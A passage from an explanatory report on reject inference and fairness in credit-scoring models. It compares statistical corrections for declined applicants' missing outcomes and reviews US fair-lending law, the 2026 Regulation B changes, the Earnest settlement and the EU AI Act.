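Unlike reweighting, this can give the right answer in the running example. The scores of B's 1,000 applicants add up to 500 and those of its 200 borrowers add up to 180, so the lender correctly estimates that the old policy approved 36% of the people who would repay. However, 800 of the 1,000 scores are for applicants below the old cutoff. If the model overstated their chances of repaying by ten percentage points on average, the lender would count 580 people who would repay and estimate 31% instead.

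Hard-cutoff augmentation labels each declined applicant as a repayer or a defaulter, depending on whether their predicted chance of repayment is above a threshold. Kozodoi and colleagues warn that this can spread the first model's errors. In the earlier example, which is an extreme case, the records contain only group membership, and the model scores everyone in A at 0.80 and everyone in B at 0.90. With a threshold of 0.85, the lender would label all 600 declined applicants in A as defaulters and all 800 in B as repayers. A model retrained with these labels would predict repayment rates of 32% for A and 98% for B, although the true rate is 50% for both.

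In parcelling, the analyst tries to avoid this by assuming that declined applicants are riskier than borrowers with the same score. The analyst sorts declined applicants into score bands and decides how much to raise the assumed default rate in each. This can account for unrecorded information only if the analyst guesses the right increase.

Applying the same rule of thumb to both groups can go wrong when past standards differed. Suppose the analyst assumes that declined applicants default three times as often as borrowers, which gives default rates of 60% for A's declined applicants and 30% for B's. The overall repayment rates are then 56% for A and 74% for B, so B still looks much safer. The correct multiples are 3.5 for A and 6 for B, because the lender selected B's borrowers more strictly. An analyst who doesn't know how strict the old standards were can't determine the correct multiples.

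Newer methods fill in outcomes for only some declined applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues label those with the most extreme scores, mark more of them as defaulters than as repayers, retrain the model and repeat until it stops improving. *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025) proposes a method that leaves out declined applicants who look too unusual and labels the rest only where the model is confident. This limits the damage from extrapolation, but the lender learns least about the people who differ most from its past borrowers.

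### Modelling unrecorded information

The economist James Heckman developed a selection model in the 1970s that allows for information missing from the data. The version for yes-or-no outcomes, by Meng and Schmidt (1985), has two equations:

approval index = effect of the recorded features + u

repayment index = effect of the recorded features + e.

The lender approves an applicant if the first index is above zero, and a borrower repays if the second is above zero. The terms u and e stand for everything unrecorded. In the model, they follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. If officers knew something useful that isn't in the file, ρ is positive, because the people they liked more than expected from the file also repaid more than expected.

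The analyst estimates both equations together. The size of the correction depends on how surprising an approval was. Among approved people who had a chance p of approval, the average of e is

ρ × φ(k) / p,

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at k, the point with a share p of the curve below it. With ρ at 0.5, the average is 0.1 standard deviations for people with a 90% chance of approval and 0.9 for those with a 10% chance. A person approved against the odds probably had a good unrecorded reason, so the model attributes more of that person's repayment to the reason and less to the file. For the same recorded features, a harshly screened group has lower chances of approval and so gets a larger correction. If the assumptions hold, this is what it takes to undo bias reversal.

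The assumptions are demanding, however. The analyst normally needs a recorded variable that affected approval but has no bearing on repayment, such as whether the branch was short of money that month. Without one, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed bell curve. And if the lender followed a recorded rule exactly, u has no variation left that could be correlated with e, so the method cannot be used.

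Conversely, a "shadow variable" predicts repayment but had no influence on approval among people with the same features and the same eventual outcome. In theory, it can identify the missing repayment rates even when approval depended on unrecorded information. *The price of a weak shadow variable* searched two credit datasets for a shadow variable and found none that was usable, because a lender trying to pick good borrowers will use any characteristic that predicts repayment, which disqualifies that characteristic.

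### How much reject inference helps

Researchers can rarely test these methods, but Banasik and Crook had data from a lender that sometimes accepted nearly everyone. They built an imitation approval rule from data on 2,540 Scottish applicants and applied it to 9,668 applicants from England and Wales. They then compared a model trained on everyone with models trained on only the top fifth, the top two fifths and so on.

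On a test sample, the model trained on the top fifth classified 70.2% of applicants correctly, compared with 73.7% for the model trained on everyone. The missing outcomes therefore lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. About two thirds of that loss came from a badly placed cutoff. If the lender had known only what share of all applicants would repay, it could have reached 72.6% without reject inference.

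Reweighting lowered accuracy to 69.2% and the AUC from 0.78 to 0.74. The Heckman-type model made almost no difference, because the estimated correlation between approval and repayment errors was close to zero. Using both methods together gave an accuracy of only 56.8%, lower than if the lender had assumed that everyone would repay.

The weights show why. In the band with the lowest estimated chances of approval, 37 approved applicants were weighted to represent 4,641 people. Of those 37, 31 repaid (84%), compared with 61% of all the applicants whom the imitation rule declined. The few low-scoring applicants who were approved were not typical of those who were declined, so giving them very large weights misled the model.

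Reject inference may also have little error to correct. At the lender's normal standard, which accepted about two thirds of applicants, a model trained only on accepted applicants predicted repayment across all applicants as well as a model trained on everyone. Nearly 30% of accepted applicants defaulted, so the model already had plenty of defaults to learn from.

Kozodoi and colleagues also concluded that reject inference has "modest potential". In their simulations, their method recovered about a quarter of the performance that the lender lost through missing outcomes, and it helped mainly when the lender accepted fewer than 20% of applicants. The Heckman-type model did badly when the lender had based approvals only on recorded features.

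Kozodoi and colleagues had more success with testing models than with training them. Their method randomly assigns each declined applicant an outcome based on an existing estimate of that person's risk, then measures the model's performance on all applicants. It repeats this many times and averages the results. In simulations, this cut the typical error in the estimated default rate from 20 percentage points to 9. The method was more accurate than testing on borrowers alone, even when the risk estimates were poor. They estimate that a lender could raise its profit by about 8% by using such tests to decide how many applicants to approve.

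Recent work has not overturned this conclusion. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* used a large real dataset to test the method that labels only familiar-looking cases with confident predictions. The method had a competitive AUC and did better than older techniques on a measure designed for reject inference, but the results showed a trade-off between the two measures. A method that scores best on one may not score best on the other, and neither assesses fairness between groups.

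There is even less evidence on group fairness. *Reject Inference* (2025), a conference abstract, warns that filling in outcomes could amplify an existing bias if protected groups make up a large share of the declined applicants, and says that researchers have given this little consideration. It outlines a comparison of several techniques on data from the online lender Lending Club but reports no results. The examples with groups A and B show that the error can also go in the other direction, overstating how often the group that the lender screened more harshly would repay. A lender therefore can't assume that a technique that makes its model more accurate will also make its decisions fairer.

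### Searching among equally accurate models

Many different models can predict defaults about equally well overall and still treat groups differently. Coston and colleagues use this fact to look for a fairer model without giving up much accuracy. The lender starts with a benchmark, such as its current model, and decides how much additional error it would tolerate. The search then solves

minimize |disparity(f)| subject to error(f) ≤ (1 + δ) × error(benchmark),

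where f is a candidate model and δ is the tolerance, for example 1%. Disparity can mean the gap in average scores between two groups, or the same gap only among people who would repay. Many other methods do the reverse and ask the lender to set an acceptable disparity, then look for the most accurate model. Coston and colleagues argue that a lender may find it easier to say how much accuracy it can afford to lose.

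A computer searches for the model by assigning a weight to prediction errors and finding the model with the lowest sum of disparity and weighted errors. It adjusts the weight and repeats until the errors are within the limit. The result may be a random mixture of two models, so a lender might have to choose at random which one scores each applicant.

Error and disparity should both be measured across all applicants, so the method first has to fill in the missing outcomes. Coston and colleagues train a separate model on funded loans to predict default. One version uses its predictions to replace only the unknown outcomes, while the other also replaces the known outcomes, which reduces the effect of chance in individual loans. Both versions assume that approval depended only on recorded features and that every type of applicant had some chance of approval.

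They tested the method on 7,414 applications for personal loans at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. The typical loan was for A$10,000. The bank funded 44.9% of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. The groups were applicants from socioeconomically disadvantaged regions and everyone else. Disadvantaged regions accounted for 21.7% of applications but 19.7% of funded loans.

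To have outcomes for everyone, the researchers used a fifth of the data to learn the patterns of funding and default, and then generated artificial decisions and outcomes for the other applicants. On this partly artificial data:

- The search reduced the gap in average predicted risk while keeping an AUC similar to the benchmarks.
- Models that filled in missing outcomes had a higher AUC than all those trained only on funded loans. Only one of the latter had a smaller gap.
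- The search also produced smaller gaps than a competing method based on reweighting.
- Tests on funded applicants alone understated the gap for every method.

The experiment favoured the method because the artificial funding decisions depended only on recorded features. The default patterns also came from very little data, since a fifth of the applications would contain only about 13 real defaults. The outcomes may therefore not reflect how the bank's declined applicants would have behaved.

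An auditor can use the same search to find out whether a model's disparity was avoidable. Coston and colleagues did this for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, using simple models based on age and the number of past offences. The gap between COMPAS's average predictions for Black and white defendants was 0.19. Among models within 1% of its accuracy, the gap ranged from −0.06 to 0.12. The comparison used only people who had been released, so it didn't test the correction for missing outcomes.

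A lender that fills in the outcomes wrongly will also choose the wrong models. If B's predicted repayment is too high, the lender may reject an accurate model and accept one that makes the same error.

### Extrapolating from lenient judges

When cases were assigned by chance to lenient and strict decision-makers, the records can show whether past decisions were unequal and help correct a model. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show how to make this correction in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2024), an earlier version of their 2025 paper on New York City bail. Their approach allows for the possibility that judges used information that was not recorded.

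They started with a conventional model that predicts misconduct before trial from 12 recorded inputs, such as past convictions and the current charge. It doesn't use race. It adds up the inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient β, and learns the coefficients from defendants whom judges released. For each input, let Γ be the difference between its average for Black and white defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. The gap in scores between such defendants is then

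Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γₖβₖ.

Suppose a past felony conviction adds 0.10 to the score, and Black defendants are 15 percentage points more likely to have one than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. This could happen if the police had pursued Black defendants more readily. The conviction input contributes 0.10 × 0.15, or 1.5 points, to the gap.

Arnold and colleagues remove the gap by subtracting Γ from each input for Black defendants, then fit new coefficients to the adjusted inputs. These inputs have the same average for Black and white defendants who would behave the same way, so any model that is a weighted sum of them has no gap either.

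Both steps can be done without knowing what each detained defendant would have done if released. They require only a few averages, such as the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, and the share who both have a past felony conviction and would commit misconduct. The researchers calculated each average among the defendants whom each judge released, compared it with the judge's release rate, and extended the trend to a judge who releases everyone. A lender with randomly assigned officers could do the same for, say, the share of applicants who are self-employed and would repay.

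The conventional model's scores were 2.5 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The new model eliminated this gap and reduced mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) by 12.1%.

Correcting for the missing outcomes alone cut the error by about 12.5% but hardly changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs closed the gap but lost a little of that accuracy. Even when the researchers built the adjustment using only released defendants, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero. So most of the unfairness in this model came from inputs that differed between groups, not from unequal release. Like the earlier bail results, this may not hold for a lender that declines most of its applicants.

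Like the earlier measure of disparate impact in bail, the method needs randomly assigned judges, including some with very high release rates. Several New York judges released 85% or more of defendants. A lender whose software makes every decision might instead use a policy change unrelated to who applied.

The guarantee also covers only average scores, so two groups can have the same average score among people with the same outcome and still pass a cutoff at different rates. In New York, gaps in the new model's release recommendations were fairly small. At the city's average detention rate, the conventional model recommended release about 5% less often for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

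### Ranges instead of single answers

If a lender doesn't trust any of these assumptions, it can calculate the full range of answers consistent with its records. In the running example, 320 of group A's 400 borrowers and 180 of group B's 200 repaid. The lender doesn't know how many of the 600 people it declined in A and the 800 in B would have repaid. The old policy could have approved anywhere from 18% of B's would-be repayers (180 of 980), if all 800 would have repaid, to 100%, if none would have.

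Adding assumptions narrows the range. The table gives the possible share of would-be repayers whom the old policy approved.

| Assumption about declined applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% to 100% | 18% to 100% |
| No more likely to repay than the group's borrowers | 40% to 100% | 20% to 100% |
| Between one third and two thirds as likely to repay as the group's borrowers | 50% to 67% | 27% to 43% |

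The true figures are 64% and 36%. With no assumption, or only the mild one in the second row, the lender can't tell which group its policy favoured. With the assumption in the third row, the ranges no longer overlap, so the policy must have favoured A, by 7 to 39 points. Because that assumption is stated openly rather than hidden in a model, the lender can debate whether it is reasonable.

*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, by Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, presents a general framework of this kind. It gives ranges for a model's performance under different assumptions about how past decision-makers selected people. An analyst can start by assuming that approval depended only on recorded features, then gradually allow unrecorded information a larger role and see at what point a conclusion no longer holds.

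*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines whether a lender could replace its current model with one that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair. Here accuracy means the share of people a model classifies correctly, and fairness means similar approval rates across the two groups. Approval rates don't depend on who would repay, so only accuracy is uncertain.

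The paper proves that the lender has to check only one way of filling in the missing outcomes, the one in which the current model is right about everyone whose outcome is missing. This is the hardest case for a challenger, because every disagreement over those people counts against it. If the challenger still outperforms the current model, it would do so whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose a lender's software declines every applicant of a certain type. In older records, loan officers approved 70 of 100 such applicants, and 65 of those 70 repaid. Even if the 30 they declined would all have defaulted, a new model that approves this type would be right about 65 people and the software about 35, so approving them is more accurate. If the officers had approved only 40 and 37 had repaid, the new model could be right about as few as 37, and the lender couldn't be sure which was more accurate.

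When improvement is certain, the paper also shows how to construct a model that achieves it without using group membership. If the lender can't rule out that its current model is already among the best, a better one may still exist, and the missing outcomes may leave too much uncertainty to tell.

The result requires data on both repayers and defaulters for every type of applicant, so it doesn't apply to the running example, where the lender has no outcomes below its cutoffs. Dropping this requirement wouldn't help B's rejected applicants with scores between 0.6 and 0.8. In the hardest case, they would all default, and the lender has no repayment records to rule this out. The paper doesn't yet include an application to real data.

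### Assumptions, data and failures compared

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Outcomes of borrowers, and features of all applicants or the target population | Approval depended only on recorded features, and every type had some chance | Hard cutoffs; very low chances of approval; unrecorded information |
| Extrapolation | All applications and borrowers' outcomes | Patterns among borrowers continue among declined applicants | Wrong shape below the cutoff; unrecorded information |
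| Parcelling | The same, plus an estimate of how much riskier declined applicants are | The estimate is right for each group | One adjustment for groups that faced different standards |
| Heckman-type model | The same as for extrapolation, preferably with a variable that affected only approval | Unrecorded factors follow a joint bell curve | No such variable; approvals that followed a recorded rule exactly |
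| Search among equally accurate models | All applications, borrowers' outcomes, group membership and a benchmark | The filled-in outcomes are right | Errors in those outcomes; types with no approvals |
| Chance assignment | Cases assigned at random to decision-makers who differ in leniency | The trend continues to 100% approval | Fully automated decisions; low approval rates |
| Bounds | All applications and borrowers' outcomes | As little as the analyst chooses | Ranges too wide to guide a decision |

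## What the law asks of lenders who train on past approvals

Two US laws prohibit discrimination in lending. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 covers home loans, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA) covers all credit. ECOA at first applied only to sex and marital status, but in 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. Neither law has a provision on the missing outcomes of declined applicants, so lenders have to work out how general rules against discrimination apply to training data that leaves those applicants out.

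### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means harming a protected group disproportionately through a policy that looks neutral and lacks a good enough justification. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) and in housing in *Texas Department of Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015).

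Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders apply these ideas for *The Fair Lending Model*. A lender can defend a policy that has a disparate impact by showing that it meets a legitimate business need. Many lenders also search for a "less discriminatory algorithm", a model that performs about as well but has a smaller gap between groups.

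In the running example, loan officers held group B to a higher cutoff than group A. If they did so because of race or sex, that was disparate treatment. A model trained on their records is harder to challenge on this ground. A lender that leaves out group membership and doesn't intend to harm group B isn't deliberately treating anyone differently, so B's applicants would probably have to rely on disparate impact.

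The chances of a legal challenge would depend on what the model predicts. Suppose the records contain only job type, and everyone in A is salaried and everyone in B is self-employed. A model that predicts past approvals then gives B lower scores than A. The lender would struggle to justify the resulting gap in approvals, because the model copies the loan officers' choices and doesn't predict repayment. A model that predicts repayment among past borrowers gives B the higher scores, through bias reversal. Group B would then have no complaint about its approval rate, even though the lender had discriminated against B and the model was wrong about both groups.

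### Corrections that use group membership

Many corrections for biased records require the lender to know each applicant's group. With the equal-opportunity cutoffs from the running example, 0.651 for A and 0.822 for B, an applicant with a score of 0.7 is approved if they are in group A but not if they are in group B. If the groups are defined by race or sex, this is disparate treatment, even though the lender meant to be fair. Better cutoffs that helped group B would also be disparate treatment.

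The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules under ECOA, takes the view in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that directly considering a protected characteristic when evaluating an application would typically violate the law. There are a few exceptions. For example, ECOA lets lenders use age in a statistically sound scoring system.

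The legal risk is lower when the lender uses group membership only to develop or test a model.

| Correction | When the lender uses group membership | Legal risk in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs by race or sex | In every decision | High, unless an exception applies |
| Adding race or sex to the score | In every decision | High, unless an exception applies |
| Reweighting past borrowers by group | While training the model | Disputed, and many lenders avoid it |
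| Choosing the fairest of several finished models | While comparing models | Lower, and some lenders' lawyers accept it |
| Random trial approvals for everyone below one cutoff | Never | Low |

Many lenders interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean they shouldn't use protected characteristics at any point when building a model. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading, but they found that it strongly affects what lenders do. At many firms, the people who build models can't see data on race or sex, and a separate team tests for bias. Some builders can't see the test results either. One engineer described colleagues who were told to change a model but not told what was wrong with it.

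One institution gives its model builders a tool that estimates bias without revealing anyone's race. The institution limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran 150 versions of a model through the tool could learn about applicants' race indirectly. Other lenders use demographic data only to choose among models they have already trained. The search among equally accurate models described earlier can be done this way, although Coston and colleagues' version uses group membership while fitting the models.

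### The federal rule of April 2026

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, had included disparate impact since 1977 under the name "effects test". In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to remove it. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and finalized the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) gives the effective date as July 21. The new text states that ECOA does not recognize the effects test. The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programs for particular groups.

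The CFPB's main argument that ECOA covers only disparate treatment is based on the law's wording. The Fair Housing Act forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court read those words as referring to the effects of an action. ECOA only forbids a creditor to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic.

Opponents point out that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans also has no wording about effects, yet the Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replies that this section contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if disparate-impact claims didn't exist, and that ECOA has nothing similar. Opponents also cite a 1976 Senate report that said courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, using *Griggs* as a guide. The CFPB considers the report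 too weak to outweigh the text.

The CFPB also worries that disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider protected characteristics and to avoid policies that would expand credit. Opponents answer that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders doing so, and that intentional discrimination is hard to prove, especially when a lender uses a complex model to make the decision.

The opponents' point seems particularly strong for models trained on past approvals, since such a model can carry a stricter standard forward without anyone intending it. But the CFPB's concern also has some basis, because a lender that finds a gap may be tempted to fix it by treating applicants differently by group. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a similar complaint about New Jersey's disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026,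 *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Opponents have also challenged the rule in court. In May 2026, two non-profits (the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy) and two companies (BLDS and SolasAI) sued the CFPB in Washington, DC. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the companies sell statistical analysis and software for fair-lending compliance, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. The plaintiffs argue that the CFPB misread ECOA. They also call the rule arbitrary and challenge the appointment of the agency's acting director, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026).

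The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed a second suit in Massachusetts on October 29, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the legal battle as ongoing that day.

Lenders can face disparate-impact claims even if the rule survives. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still applies to home loans, and some states have their own laws. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of ECOA. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have held that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding.

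The larger practical change may be in how closely regulators supervise lenders. The people Black and colleagues interviewed said that regular examinations by regulators, more than lawsuits, drove their work on discrimination. Before the new rule, the CFPB had already said in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments based only on statistical evidence, and a biased training sample is hard to detect without such evidence.

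### Special purpose credit programs

ECOA allows lenders to run special purpose credit programs, which offer credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. Under the old version of Regulation B, a for-profit lender needed a written plan that identified the people it meant to help. Those people had to belong to a class that would probably be refused credit, or offered worse terms, under the lender's usual standards. The lender could then require participants to share a characteristic such as race or sex, and could ask applicants about it.

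Under the old test, lenders had a possible legal route to trial approvals for a harshly screened group, such as group B's applicants with scores between 0.6 and 0.8. A lender could have proposed a program for them without having their repayment records, because the test depended on who would be denied credit rather than who would repay.

The 2026 rule largely closes this route. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, its guide to Regulation B, explains that the rule bars these programs from using race, colour, national origin or sex as a shared characteristic and places further requirements on for-profit lenders. NCLC, a consumer group whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs in the Massachusetts case, says the rule practically eliminates them at for-profit lenders. Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reports that the CFPB has also withdrawn its 2020 guidance, which it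 considers "now outdated", on setting up such programs.

The plaintiffs argue that these programs help overcome past and present discrimination. The CFPB cites a 2025 presidential order on ending "illegal preferences" as part of the background to its rule. ECOA itself still exempts some programs, including those that nonprofits run for economically disadvantaged people.

For-profit lenders can still learn about declined applicants without using group membership. For example, a lender could approve a random share of everyone just below its cutoff, or of everyone with a thin credit file, as long as it didn't choose thin files as a stand-in for race.

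### Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest

In July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, includes allegations about models based on past human decisions. Earnest denied all the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could in practice overrule its models on approvals and prices. The company had no written policy on when to make such exceptions and no practice for recording them. Underwriters had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance in it on how to balance them. An underwriter might, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. Some applicants in similar financial circumstances got different results.

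The Attorney General made separate allegations about two models:

- **Refinancing loans:** Earnest trained the model on "arbitrary, discretionary human selections on particular variables", without firm procedures for checking whether those variables predicted default.
- **New student loans:** Earnest designed the model, at least in part, "to replicate the arbitrary and unfair and deceptive" decisions it had made on refinancing applications.

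The allegation about refinancing seems mainly about people choosing a model's inputs. According to the document, an early version was a scorecard for which people selected the variables and weights they thought would predict default. One variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the Attorney General said penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants.

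The allegation about new student loans is closer to bias inheritance, where a model learns to repeat past decisions. The Massachusetts Attorney General's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), makes this difference hard to see because it mentions only training on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". Neither allegation concerns the missing outcomes of declined applicants. The Attorney General also did not allege that underwriters had deliberately demanded more from one racial group.

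Even so, the settlement requires Earnest to keep records that would help with the problem. For every application, it must store the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction and whether it approved the loan. It must also store the repayment history of each loan it makes. An analyst could use these records to reweight past borrowers, extrapolate from them to declined applicants or calculate a range of possible repayment rates.

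Until June 2023, Earnest automatically declined applicants who were neither citizens nor green-card holders. The settlement bans this rule and any model that replicates it. But if Earnest never lent to these applicants, it has no repayment records for them, and the settlement includes no guidance on how to estimate their risk in a new model.

State law still matters after the federal change. The Attorney General argued that Earnest's use of college default rates violated ECOA because of its effects, an interpretation the CFPB has since rejected. But the settlement also rests on a Massachusetts law against unfair business practices, which doesn't depend on the CFPB's rule.

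### What lenders test

Every interviewee who worked at a regulated lender told Black and colleagues that their firm had a fair-lending team. These teams usually start by checking a model's inputs for protected characteristics, close stand-ins for them, and variables with no sensible connection to credit. Some firms sort variables into green, yellow and red lists. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, also get a disparate-impact test.

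A common measure is the adverse impact ratio, one group's approval rate divided by another's. In the running example, the old policy approved 20% of group B and 40% of group A, for a ratio of 0.5. Most non-mortgage lenders estimate applicants' race from surnames and addresses.

The ratio counts how many applicants were declined, but not how they would have repaid. Black and colleagues describe no lender that tested this, though their sample left out smaller institutions, and credit modellers elsewhere in a firm may use reject inference to improve accuracy. Still, the tests they describe could detect a gap in approvals without showing whether it reflected real differences in risk.

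One institution tests for discrimination by comparing the default rates a model predicts for each group with the default rates of that group's past borrowers. If the predicted gap between groups is no wider than the historical gap, the institution considers the risk of discrimination low and the remaining gap justified.

This reasoning fails when past approvals distorted the historical rates. In the earlier example, the two groups of applicants were identical, but B's borrowers defaulted more often than A's because the lender chose half of B's borrowers at random. A model that repeated this false difference would pass the test.

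Lenders also search for less discriminatory models in very different ways. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few firms build thousands of versions and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. Others accept no loss of performance. If a lender measures performance only on past borrowers, a strict limit on that loss could lead it to reject a model that is better at judging the applicants it used to decline.

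### Unequal accuracy

Fair-lending tests usually compare approval rates or interest rates. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2026) argues that regulators should also compare how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group.

Equal approval rates can hide a large difference in accuracy. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would repay, and a lender approves 400 people from each. The scores are noisier for the second group, so only 240 of its borrowers repay, compared with 320 in the first. The adverse impact ratio is 1 because the approval rates are equal, but the lender approves 64% of the applicants who would repay in the first group and 48% in the second.

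Caro and colleagues argue that the usual focus on equal outcomes has failed to address deep inequalities and discouraged lenders from trying machine learning and new kinds of data. They want future guidance, enforcement and supervision to explicitly cover differences in accuracy.

The proposal fits the evidence that US credit scores are less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. A lender can't measure the 64% and 48% from its own records, but regulators could perhaps do so with credit-bureau data on applicants' other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did. Remedies may be harder to find, because Blattner and Nelson's better models barely narrowed the gap. A lender might therefore fail the test without having a more accurate model to switch to.

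### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates training data more directly. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Under Article 10, the training data for high-risk systems must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must check the data for gaps and for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its later inputs.

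The text doesn't mention declined applicants or missing repayment outcomes, but it seems broad enough to cover both. A lender uses its model on all applicants, and borrowers approved under unequal standards don't represent that group well. The wording about outputs and later inputs also describes a lender that retrains its model on loans that an earlier version approved.

It is less clear what the lender would have to do. The lender could argue that its data are "sufficiently" representative because nobody has repayment records for people who never got loans. Article 10 doesn't require trial approvals or any particular statistical correction. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, note that the law doesn't specify how developers should show they have done enough to detect and reduce bias.

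The EU has given lenders more time to prepare. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027.

Ceccon and colleagues tested some of the biases that developers might look for, using seven datasets that included German credit records. They found that removing some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data generally did less harm than mislabelling the group's good outcomes as bad. But they checked their models on unbiased test data, which a lender with only its own borrowers' records doesn't have. They also appear to have removed people without regard to their risk, whereas a lender removes the people it considers least likely to repay. A lender that only counted its borrowers from each group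 could therefore find no underrepresentation and still have a badly biased sample.
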